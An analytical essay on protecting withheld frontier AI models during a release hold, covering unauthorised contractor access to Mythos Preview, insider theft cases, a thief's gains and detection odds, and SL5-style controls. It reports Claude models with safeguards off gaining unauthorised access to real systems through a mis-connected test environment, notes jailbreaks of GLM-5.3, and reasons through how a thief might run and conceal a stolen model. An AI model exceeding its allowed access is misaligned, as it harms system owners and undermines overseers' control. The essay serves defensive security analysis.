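The group had been using the model regularly when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, though not for cybersecurity purposes, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a Reuters account carried by Arab News. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

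So the restriction failed on its first day, though the users were apparently only curious. Lindner told Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" had got in, China had already done so too. Lindner offered no evidence of Chinese access, and the inference is only partly sound. An intelligence service could certainly have found a contractor with a working key, since amateurs did. But this group was already looking for unreleased models and happened to include the right contractor, so its success does not prove that every capable group succeeded. It also provides very little evidence about theft of the weights, which the contractor's credentials could not reach.

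### One episode or two

In its August risk report, Anthropic described an incident that closely resembles this one. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

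Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the two accounts in writing about the August report. Several details match, however:

- Exactly two weeks passed between the announcement and Bloomberg's report, which fits the two weeks that Mythos Preview was reachable.
- Both accounts involve contractors and an environment belonging to a vendor.
- Both have Anthropic learning of the access from outsiders in April.
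- Hackread's mention of API keys fits the key in Anthropic's account.

The accounts also differ. Bloomberg's sources described an online group that included one contractor, while Anthropic described several contractors and did not mention an online group. Press accounts emphasise a guessed address, while Anthropic emphasises a flaw in a platform. These could easily be parts of the same incident. If contractors had already obtained a key and were using it on other models, a member of the group who guessed the new model's address on 7 April could have reached Mythos Preview with the same key. The outside tip may even have been Bloomberg's request for comment.

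The two accounts therefore very probably describe one episode and should not be counted as two failures of the hold. If they were separate, outsiders would have reached the withheld model twice in one month, both times through vendors, which would suggest considerably weaker access controls.

The response came within ninety minutes of the tip, which is fast, but unauthorised people had already had access to the model for about two weeks, more than a fifth of the nine-week hold. Anthropic's own monitoring had not stopped them. Their requests came from a vendor's environment with a valid key, so they probably looked much like the vendor's ordinary work. Without the tip, the access could have lasted much longer.

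The contractors also had access to the model with fewer safeguards than public customers would have had. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on the contractors' access route. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low, and thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for a biological weapon, but worries much more that somebody used the access for distillation.

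That worry is reasonable given the time available. Someone copying the model would have to collect a transcript every two minutes, day and night, to reach the roughly 10,000 in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack within two weeks. A script could easily do this, but a few curious people typing questions could not. Reviewing the logs should reveal the pattern. A hostile state with the same key could instead have asked a small number of questions about particular software, kept the answers, and left a record that looked like a tester's normal work.

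### The suspected Chinese access in June

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

The next day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published by the news site Semafor, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person, described only as familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which organisation had gained access, how it had done so, or how the White House had found out.

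The presidential adviser David Sacks gave a different explanation on X that day. He wrote that the government had been warned about a jailbreak of Fable 5 and had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Dario Amodei refused and the administration then reluctantly issued the controls. Both Semafor and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) describe the post as being about the jailbreak, not Chinese access.

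Anthropic's account is closer to Sacks's on the reason for the order, but not on the company's conduct. Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. A spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its discussions of the jailbreak and the controls.

These accounts can all be true. Semafor's source said the suspicion was only part of the reason, and the government might not have told the company about a suspicion based on secret intelligence. The order barred foreigners, which fits the suspicion quite well and would be an odd response to a jailbreak, since a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and officials who wanted to act within hours may just have used the power they had.

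It is unclear which model the group allegedly accessed. Semafor described a model called "Mythos" that launched in April, which fits Mythos Preview. The Washington Examiner, summarising Semafor, named Mythos 5, which had been available for only three days when the order arrived. If it was the preview, the group could have got in at any time over two months, possibly through a vendor, as the Discord group did. If it was Mythos 5, the group would have had to get in, and the government to notice, within those three days.

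Either way, the claim was about access to the model. Albergotti mentioned distillation as a danger if China could use the model, but did not report that anyone had copied its weights. Cutting off customers would not have stopped a thief who already had a copy from using it, so the order suggests that officials were worried about use of the model.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, according to a notice written for Claude that Willison (2026) reproduces. That does not show whether the suspicion was right. Officials may have decided it was unfounded, closed the route, or never considered it very important. Fable and Mythos were absent from the hacking cases that Anthropic reported in September, but this is only weak evidence against Chinese access, since the company needed an outside tip to discover the misuse in April. The reported access therefore remains a suspicion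 from one anonymous source, too uncertain to count as a second breach.

### Employees who took secrets

Theft by AI companies' own staff is better documented, because courts have examined it. None of the cases found so far involves the weights of a withheld model, but they show how an employee can remove valuable material and how long it takes for legal action to follow.

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models, including designs for its chips. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded the material to a personal Google Cloud account. Reuters' *Ex Google engineers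 conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the thefts began while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting Ding.

In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, and that prosecutors had documents indicating plans to reproduce and improve Google's computing platform for China's needs.

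Google detected the removal of the files, reported it and testified at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Before the removal was detected, Ding had been able to keep copying for about eleven months. The small amount of data helps to explain this. Even at a megabyte a page, 2,000 pages come to two gigabytes, one two-thousandth of a four-terabyte model. A cap on outgoing data would not have been much use against so little data copied over so long, but a rule that allowed uploads only to approved cloud accounts, like the one on Anthropic's list, might have helped.

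A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it.

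The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000.

This is not a proven case of Chinese state espionage, though the Justice Department presented it as one after the verdict. The acquittal also shows how hard it is to prove a state connection, even with the thief in court and the stolen files in evidence. An intelligence service can work through a private company, and the insider may never learn who the final customer is. Court records therefore probably undercount thefts that benefit states.

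The best-known dispute between American AI companies began in August 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Bloomberg's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Li took secrets about the Grok chatbot to bring to OpenAI, and suddenly resigned three days after selling about $7 million of company shares. According to xAI, Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing the secrets and trying to hide the theft.

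Those are one side's allegations. The law firm Beck Reed Riden says in *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) that the FBI was also investigating Li by February 2026. Li's answers in the civil case could therefore help prosecutors, but staying silent could count against Li in that case.

xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed a first version of the suit in February 2026 and a second in June, this time without leave to try again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew Li might have done so. Asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Lin reasoned, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).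 The ruling cleared OpenAI of xAI's claims but did not decide whether Li had stolen anything.

The law works too slowly to protect a model while it is being withheld. Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began, and the sentence came two and a half years after that. A prosecution can punish an insider and perhaps deter the next one, but it can't recover a copy that has already left the country. Even as a deterrent, a year in prison is a small risk compared with what a state might pay for a withheld model.

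Ding wanted to build a company, and Li, if xAI is right, wanted to bring something to a new employer. Plans like these leave signs an employer can look for, such as a startup registered abroad or a sudden resignation after a share sale. An employee who copies weights for an intelligence service doesn't need to start a company or resign, and may be more useful to that service by staying until the next model is ready.

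## What a thief would gain, for how long, and whether anyone would notice

An intelligence service that steals a model's weights still needs enough suitable chips, software to run the model and connect it to hacking tools, and people who can turn its answers into operations. How much it gains depends on how soon everyone else has an equally capable model and whether the developer discovers the theft in time to respond.

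### Running the copy

Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos Preview. In the week of the announcement, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that it had about 8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Estimates at the time put leading models at 3 to 5 trillion, and Mythos cost five times as much to use as Claude Opus. Lambert estimated that running a model of that size would take roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, and that it might run slowly. He told readers not to treat these figures as fact.

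These figures are at least consistent with each other. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 of them hold 8 terabytes, enough for 8 trillion parameters at one byte each. Running the model takes additional memory, so a thief would have to compress the weights further or use more chips. At Lambert's price, running the model would cost about $630,000 for nine weeks and $3.7 million for a year, which any serious intelligence service could afford.

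Getting the chips is not a great obstacle for a state either, even one under American export controls. About 10% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. China's smaller share limits how many large models its companies can train and how many customers they can serve, but a hundred chips are a tiny part of that share. A shortage would mainly limit how much software the thief could search at once.

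The software is harder to judge. A model that hacks needs a "harness", meaning the programs that let it run commands, read files and keep track of a long task. Lambert thought Mythos's harness probably had innovations of its own, which a thief with only the weights would lack. But harnesses can leak too. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* recalled that in late March Anthropic had accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its harness for programming. A harness is also far smaller than the weights, so a spy who could reach both would be unlikely to leave it behind.

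Skilled operators matter because finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how staff at the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A real attacker would still have had to put the page online and get the right people to open it, which is work that intelligence services employ people to do.

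A large ransomware gang could also afford $10,000 a day. Renting a hundred connected chips without the owner asking what they were for would be harder, and stealing the weights would be much harder. Small gangs would fail at both. Lambert concluded that tools like Mythos would strengthen the best attackers, but not every teenager on the internet.

A state that stole a model could give a copy of the weights to an ally or a friendly criminal group, but it would then lose control of them. It could keep control by running the model for the recipient as a private service, but the recipient would learn that the state had the model. The simplest option would be to keep the model secret and hand over individual exploits, which fit in an email and could have come from anywhere. The recipients would then need neither chips nor much skill. The cost of running the model favours states, but because exploits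 can be shared this way, that cost protects potential victims less than it first appears to.

### What the capability is worth

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the clearest public measurement of what such a model can do without its safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. The network imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier tests of this kind, but did not plant one in Zero Energy.

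GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts without human help, which is good evidence that its true success rate on this network is above about 78%. The attempts took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

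Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack through the public product:

- AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords or other credentials.

The first condition is the relevant one for judging a theft, because a thief would also run the model without safeguards. The setup error matters less if the thief is an intelligence service than if it is an amateur. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the error put the models in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, and intelligence services are good at getting footholds. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because the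 test provides no evidence on whether the model could avoid detection, and an intruder who is removed after an hour may gain very little. The simulated network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the model had fewer ways in but also less to get through.

The cost of each attack would depend on how many the thief ran at once. If Lambert's hundred chips, a guess about a different model, ran one attack at a time, a 15.4-hour attack would cost about $6,400. They would have to run about 38 at once to bring the cost down to $168 each. A state could easily afford either price. It would mainly gain scale, because it could attack hundreds of organisations that had never been worth a skilled team's time.

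Mythos Preview was less capable at hacking than this. In April it became the first model to complete an older AISI test, which involved attacking a small, weakly defended network with a planted attack route. Somebody who stole it that month would have had a model that was very good at finding flaws but could not necessarily take over a well-built network by itself.

Lambert doubts that even a public leak of Mythos in April would have been a catastrophe. GLM-5.3 has comparable ability, in Lambert's view, and more than a month after Z.ai published its weights there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert therefore expected that a leak would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime rather than changed the risk altogether. Many critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in a rush that people in the industry called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the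 argument but admitted to being nervous about it.

The comparison with GLM-5.3 probably understates the harm of an April theft. By the time that model appeared, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair flaws that would still have been open to a thief in April. Criminals who download an open model also tend to leave visible victims, while a spy may read a ministry's email for a year without anyone noticing.

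A stolen model would also help a state defend itself. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China, quoted by ChinaTalk, complained that Chinese companies were shut out of Glasswing although China's banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software. They expected Chinese vendors to have to find and repair the flaws without Anthropic's information. The state could use a stolen copy to find the flaws in its own systems. The analysts did not suggest stealing the model, but their complaint points to a motive for theft that exists only while outsiders cannot use the model.

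### How long the lead lasts

The thief's lead ends when others can get an equally good model without stealing it. Most of the evidence on when that happens comes from tests of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had made public by mid-September.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares open and closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the main scores and warns that some are based on only a few tests.

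| Model | Release or announcement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | by mid-September 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 171 |

Anthropic's own tests put the Chinese model closer to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it too could build complete exploits by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They wrote that the rival models Glasswing was meant to prepare defenders for "have now arrived", less than six months after it was announced.

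The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, and the model did less well. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. These findings are compatible if open models catch up sooner at building a single exploit than at carrying out a whole operation. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a rival that gives its weights away, though the American government's testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

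The best closed models gained 14 points on the index between March and September, or about 2.3 a month. If open models improve as fast, they will close the five-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in about two months, roughly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. By this rough estimate, someone who stole the model on the day of the announcement would have had a lead of six to eight months over open models. Stealing it earlier, while only Anthropic's staff were using it, would have added a few weeks.

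An average can hide sudden jumps, however. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months apart, yet Sol always failed on Zero Energy and Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A lead of a few months could therefore allow an attacker to succeed almost every time against a kind of target they would otherwise be unable to attack.

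A state may also gain less than the lead over open models suggests, because its own companies or laboratories may have unpublished models that are better than the open ones. A stolen copy gets no updates, and by September the developers' best models were well ahead of Mythos Preview, so defenders with restricted access to those newer models would have had better tools than the thief.

### The double effect of a short gap

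Just Security argues that withholding a model only buys time, partly because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. A short gap makes both withholding a model and stealing its weights less valuable, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Suppose a developer starts withholding a model, a state steals the weights at the end of month 2, and rivals publish an equally good model at the end of month 8. The thief's lead is six months at most, or five if it needs a month to get the model running. If the developer releases the model with filters in month 6, most defenders can then use it for ordinary work, but the thief stays ahead of them in hacking ability until month 8.

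On the worked example's invented repair curve, repairs have averted 18% of the harm from release by the end of month 2 and 46% by the end of month 8. The defenders' head start is therefore only about two-fifths as effective against the thief as against everyone else. The table varies the month in which rivals catch up.

| Rivals match the model at the end of | Harm from release averted if the hold lasts until then | Thief's lead after a theft at the end of month 2 |
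|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 31% | 2 months |
| Month 8 | 46% | 6 months |
| Month 14 | 55% | 12 months |

If rivals catch up in month 4 instead of month 8, the hold loses about a third of its benefit, while the thief loses two-thirds of its lead. Even someone who stole the weights on the first day would lose half their lead. On these assumptions, a short gap weakens the objection from theft more than it reduces the hold's benefit, because defenders make their most valuable repairs early. The result would be different if repairs started slowly, for example because partners needed months to set up their teams.

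Withholding the model may itself lengthen the time rivals need to catch up, because it hinders distillation, the training of other models on its outputs. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs that ChinaTalk translates, argued that trailing companies would also find it harder to learn how the leading models solve problems. If so, each month of withholding delays rivals further, which gives defenders more time but also makes stolen weights worth more.

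### Whether the developer would know

Investigators usually measure "dwell time", the period between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reported in *M-Trends 2025* a median of 11 days for its cases in 2024, and 26 days where the warning came from outside the victim organisation. Those cases include attacks by ransomware gangs, which announce themselves to get paid. Spies stay hidden much longer. In September 2025 Google's researchers described a suspected Chinese group that had hidden in American technology and legal firms for an average of 393 days.

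In eleven days, a thief with an uncapped connection could copy a four-terabyte model many times. If detection took 393 days, the developer in the example would discover a month-2 break-in in about month 15, seven months after the thief's lead had ended. An AI developer should watch its weights more closely than a law firm watches its email, but Anthropic learned of the contractors' use of Mythos Preview only from an outside tip.

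If the developer misses the copying, it may still notice the model being used, but much of that use leaves no trace outside the thief's premises. To look for flaws in a browser or an operating system, the thief needs only a copy of the software and its own chips. It can search day and night, test exploits on its own machines and store the ones that work. Victims encounter these exploits only when the thief attacks them.

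The thief has good reason to limit the number of those attacks. Each one may expose the flaw it exploits, which the software's maker can then fix. A run of unusually good attacks may also suggest that somebody has the withheld model, and the developer could respond by giving far more defenders access to it. Suppose each operation has a 2% chance of revealing the theft. The chance that the theft is still secret would be 82% after 10 operations, but only 13% after 100. A careful service would therefore save the model for targets it could not reach in other ways.

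That restraint may not last. As rivals approach the model's abilities, other people start to find the same flaws and the stored exploits lose their value. In the example, the thief might attack very little until month 6 and then use much of its stock of exploits before month 8. By then the attacks would also be harder to link to a theft, since a good open model or a talented person might have found the same flaws. During Black October, when new critical flaws were appearing constantly, a few more would hardly have stood out.

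This leaves the developer dependent on luck or an allied intelligence service to discover a theft. The service may see the model running on a foreign network or hear officials discuss it. Its warning would probably be secret and incomplete, like the reported suspicion in June that a China-linked group had used Mythos, so the developer would have to act without being certain.

### Once theft is suspected

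A developer that suspects weight theft can still shorten the thief's lead. Warning governments is the least burdensome step and the easiest to justify on weak evidence. Officials can check the suspicion against their own intelligence and tell the operators of power stations and hospitals to look for intruders. American agencies already knew in December about AI companies' unpublished findings in cryptography, so a working channel exists. But the warning must stay secret at first, or the thief may use its best exploits before defenders can fix the flaws. It will be hard to keep secret if the developer also warns foreign governments, which may be more likely targets than the American one.

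Giving more defenders restricted access addresses the problem more directly. The main objection is that someone may misuse the new accounts, but this objection is weaker once a hostile state already has the model without any safeguards. Criminals still do not have it, so the developer would want to check the new members, and would also need enough computers to serve them. Preparing a list of additional organisations in advance would save weeks.

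Fixing flaws faster could also help attackers. In open-source projects, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the correction to the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 per working exploit. Rushing out thousands of fixes could therefore reveal exploitable flaws to criminals who never had the stolen model. Software makers would have to deliver updates almost as soon as they publish the code, and tell customers which ones to install first.

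Ending the hold is the most drastic response, and the earlier example gives a rough test of when it is worthwhile. Suppose the developer planned a six-month hold and suspects a theft at the end of month 2. Continuing the hold would avert another 21.6 units of harm from release. But if a thief has the weights, continuing would also add up to 100 units of harm, the difference between a theft during the hold and one after release. Release is then better if the probability of theft is above about 22%. The 100 units assume that release protects defenders immediately, but defenders would need weeks to use the model and install repairs. If release averted only half as much harm, the threshold would be 43%.

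Wider restricted access would prevent part of that harm without giving criminals the model, which further raises the threshold for ending the hold. A modest suspicion of theft would justify warning governments, and a stronger one would justify widening access. Ending the hold makes sense only if theft is likely and restricted access cannot reach the defenders who need it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a plan of this kind. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to develop and rehearse internal procedures for a security incident involving model weights, but those procedures are not public. A developer has reason to keep some details secret, particularly what evidence would make it suspect a theft. It could still say whom it would warn, how quickly, and which organisations would get access next, so that those organisations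 could have staff and accounts ready.

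## Raising security during a hold: measures, costs and legal duties

A hold gives the developer some weeks or months to improve its defences against theft. Anthropic tried to do this in 2026, and its account is the most detailed public evidence of how much a company can change in that time.

### Anthropic's effort from April 2026

In early April, around the time of the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring could not handle. The company was also adding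 computing infrastructure too quickly for a security operation of fixed size to keep up.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. If the 150 engineers were away for two or three months, they did about 25 to 40 person-years of work, though only part of it went into protecting weights.

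Several of the resulting changes make theft harder:

- Fewer people and programs have standing access, meaning permission that never lapses, to systems that contain weights or customer data.
- Computing clusters block all outbound traffic unless somebody has specifically allowed it.
- Internal services check each other's identity before communicating, which hampers an intruder who has taken over one machine.
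- Engineers retired old configurations and shared services, and tightened the isolated environments in which programs run.
- Monitoring covers more of what happens on each machine.

Anthropic has not published how many accounts it closed or how it measured the improvement, so outsiders cannot tell how far the theft rate fell. In August the company still did not claim to be safe from states, but it may have been much harder for a criminal group to steal from in July than in March.

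Anthropic has admitted that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests with their cyber safeguards off, in an outside organisation's test environment that had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had largely relied on the set-up of that environment as the only layer of defence. The incidents are relevant to theft, although no model was stolen in them, because testers use models with reduced safeguards, the form a thief would most want. The contractors who misused Mythos Preview in April also got in through an outside organisation. Anthropic has since asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to seal the test environment, keep API keys outside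 it and monitor each run as it happens.

The effort also came late relative to the hold. Anthropic was already training Mythos Preview in February, so early versions of the weights existed at least a month before the company-wide work began. Most teams finished the work at about the time the hold on this class of model ended.

The timing of security work makes a large difference in a short hold. Suppose again that the work cuts the theft rate from 1.2 a year to 0.3. Over a nine-week hold, the chance of theft is 19% at the old rate, 12% if the work is finished halfway through, and 5% if it is finished before the hold starts. A developer that expects a short hold therefore has to do most of the work before it has the model, though late work still protects the next model.

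Anthropic had followed that order a year earlier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting its ASL-3 protections in place when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

### Which attacker each measure stops

The fullest public list of stronger measures is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft with 43 controls in ten families. The task force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft's threat model is an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion.

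The table lists the main measures. The times are rough estimates based on Anthropic's experience and on the draft's account of what needs years of planning.

| Measure | Attacker it mainly stops | Time a developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and accounts | Hackers with stolen logins, and staff who do not need access | Days to weeks |
| Two-person approval | One dishonest employee, or a hacker using one employee's account | Weeks |
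| Blocked or limited outbound traffic | Anyone copying the weights over the network | Weeks in software, longer in hardware |
| Isolated clusters | Hackers who are already inside the company's ordinary network | Months, or years for a purpose-built site |
| Checked hardware | States that tamper with chips or physically attack machines | Years |

Closing accounts requires no new equipment, but its effect on the total risk may be modest. In the invented example of 50 employees with access to the weights, insiders added 0.1 a year to the theft rate. Limiting access to ten employees would reduce that to 0.02. If other routes add 0.4, the total falls only from 0.5 to 0.42, and the chance of theft over six months from 22% to 19%. A developer therefore has to secure several routes at once.

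Two-person approval is stronger when no software setting can waive it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting the secret that unlocks the weights, so that neither person can unlock them alone. One of the two must be a "custodian" who has passed the most thorough vetting. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present in any area where staff can reach the protected network.

For isolation, the draft describes a "weight enclave", a separate group of machines in one building. Only these machines can load the weights, and they run only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot type new code into them directly. A hacker who controlled an employee's account, as Hacktron did at OpenAI, would still be outside the enclave.

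Hardware checks address attacks that good software cannot stop. A chip that a state had altered at the factory could bypass every software rule running on it. The draft requires buyers to test a sample of AI chips for counterfeits and tampering before accepting them. It also calls for chips that decrypt the weights only internally and block access by the host computer. Current products do not fully meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the host's processor for part of that protection, and commercial designs are generally not designed to resist physical attacks.

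### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

The time needed to copy a model over a network is the model's size divided by the connection speed. Five terabytes is 5 million megabytes, so copying a model of that size at 10 megabytes a second takes 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days. At 1 megabyte a second it takes about 58 days.

A limit also restricts legitimate use. The last column of the table shows how much text could leave each day, assuming about four bytes per token.

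| Outbound limit | Time to copy 5 terabytes | Text that could leave per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 14 hours | 2.2 trillion tokens |
| 10 megabytes a second | 5.8 days | 216 billion tokens |
| 1 megabyte a second | 58 days | 22 billion tokens |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 19 months | 2.2 billion tokens |

A limit of 1 megabyte a second on total outgoing traffic would let each of 150 partner organisations receive 144 million tokens a day, worth $18,000 at Mythos Preview's price. Few would notice such a limit, and even a tenth of that amount would allow serious work. A public service producing a trillion tokens a day would need an average of 46 megabytes a second, which is enough to steal the whole model in 30 hours. A tight limit on total traffic is therefore practical only during a hold.

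The 58 days is slightly less than the nine weeks Anthropic held this class of model. A six-month hold would need a limit of about 0.3 megabytes a second. A developer should count the time from the day the weights became worth stealing, which may be long before it announces the hold.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the attempt. They give no figure, because the right limit depends on the model's size and how long the developer needs to protect it. They note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the answers that have to be sent out. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies should protect the models they use internally, points out that Anthropic enforces its own limit through the network, whereas SL4 would require hardware enforcement.

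### What a hold is too short for

Much of the SL5 draft concerns things that nobody can build during a hold. The most sensitive areas need alarms, double-door entrances, continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers emit. American agencies use similar rooms to handle secret intelligence. Chipmakers have to include the required security features before a design goes into production, so a developer must ask for them years in advance.

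The task force aims to let companies reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by IST, which hosted the project. The task force does not expect companies to operate at SL5 from now on. On that timeline, even a company with the buildings and chips ready would need longer than the nine weeks of the Mythos hold, unless it started while the model was still in training.

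The draft also leaves open whether private background checks can be good enough against a state, and whether two distant sites can safely share a network connection. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed and are named in the acknowledgements, but this does not commit either company to adopting the draft.

Research secrets need separate protection, because a rival that obtained them could build an equivalent model sooner, which would shorten the time a hold is useful. RAND sets out five levels of protection for these secrets, matching its levels for model weights. The first two are ordinary good practice and put little burden on staff. The third adds formal document classification, an insider-threat programme, a segmented network and supplier checks. Developers can probably begin these measures today.

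RAND's main principle for protecting secrets is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person and system holds only part of the knowledge. At the top two security levels, this could involve isolated offices, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations. RAND advises organisations that might eventually need those levels to start planning now for the measures that take longest. It also accepts that a company may reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its secrets. That seems the sensible priority during a hold, because a thief could use stolen weights within weeks but would need a long and expensive training run to use stolen methods.

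### What better security costs

Security work takes engineers away from building products, and requiring a second person's approval slows researchers down. Mehta notes that the isolation and restricted access Rosen recommends could slow the development of new models. In *Security*, Thiergart went further and said that the loss of productivity from compartmentalisation like that in American intelligence programmes would be "prohibitive". She added that government clearances take too long for the industry, that companies could not replace their many foreign technical staff, and that few engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

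*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a cheaper approach, differential security, in which a company gives stronger protection, roughly SL4 or higher, only to internal models that are riskier than its best public one. A withheld hacking model would clearly qualify, as would its variants, such as a version without refusal training that safety researchers use. The company would need a full inventory of these copies, since some never go through the tests that would show how dangerous they are. The essay also advises companies to ask staff how the rules would affect their work, because proposals that ignore this burden tend not to be adopted.

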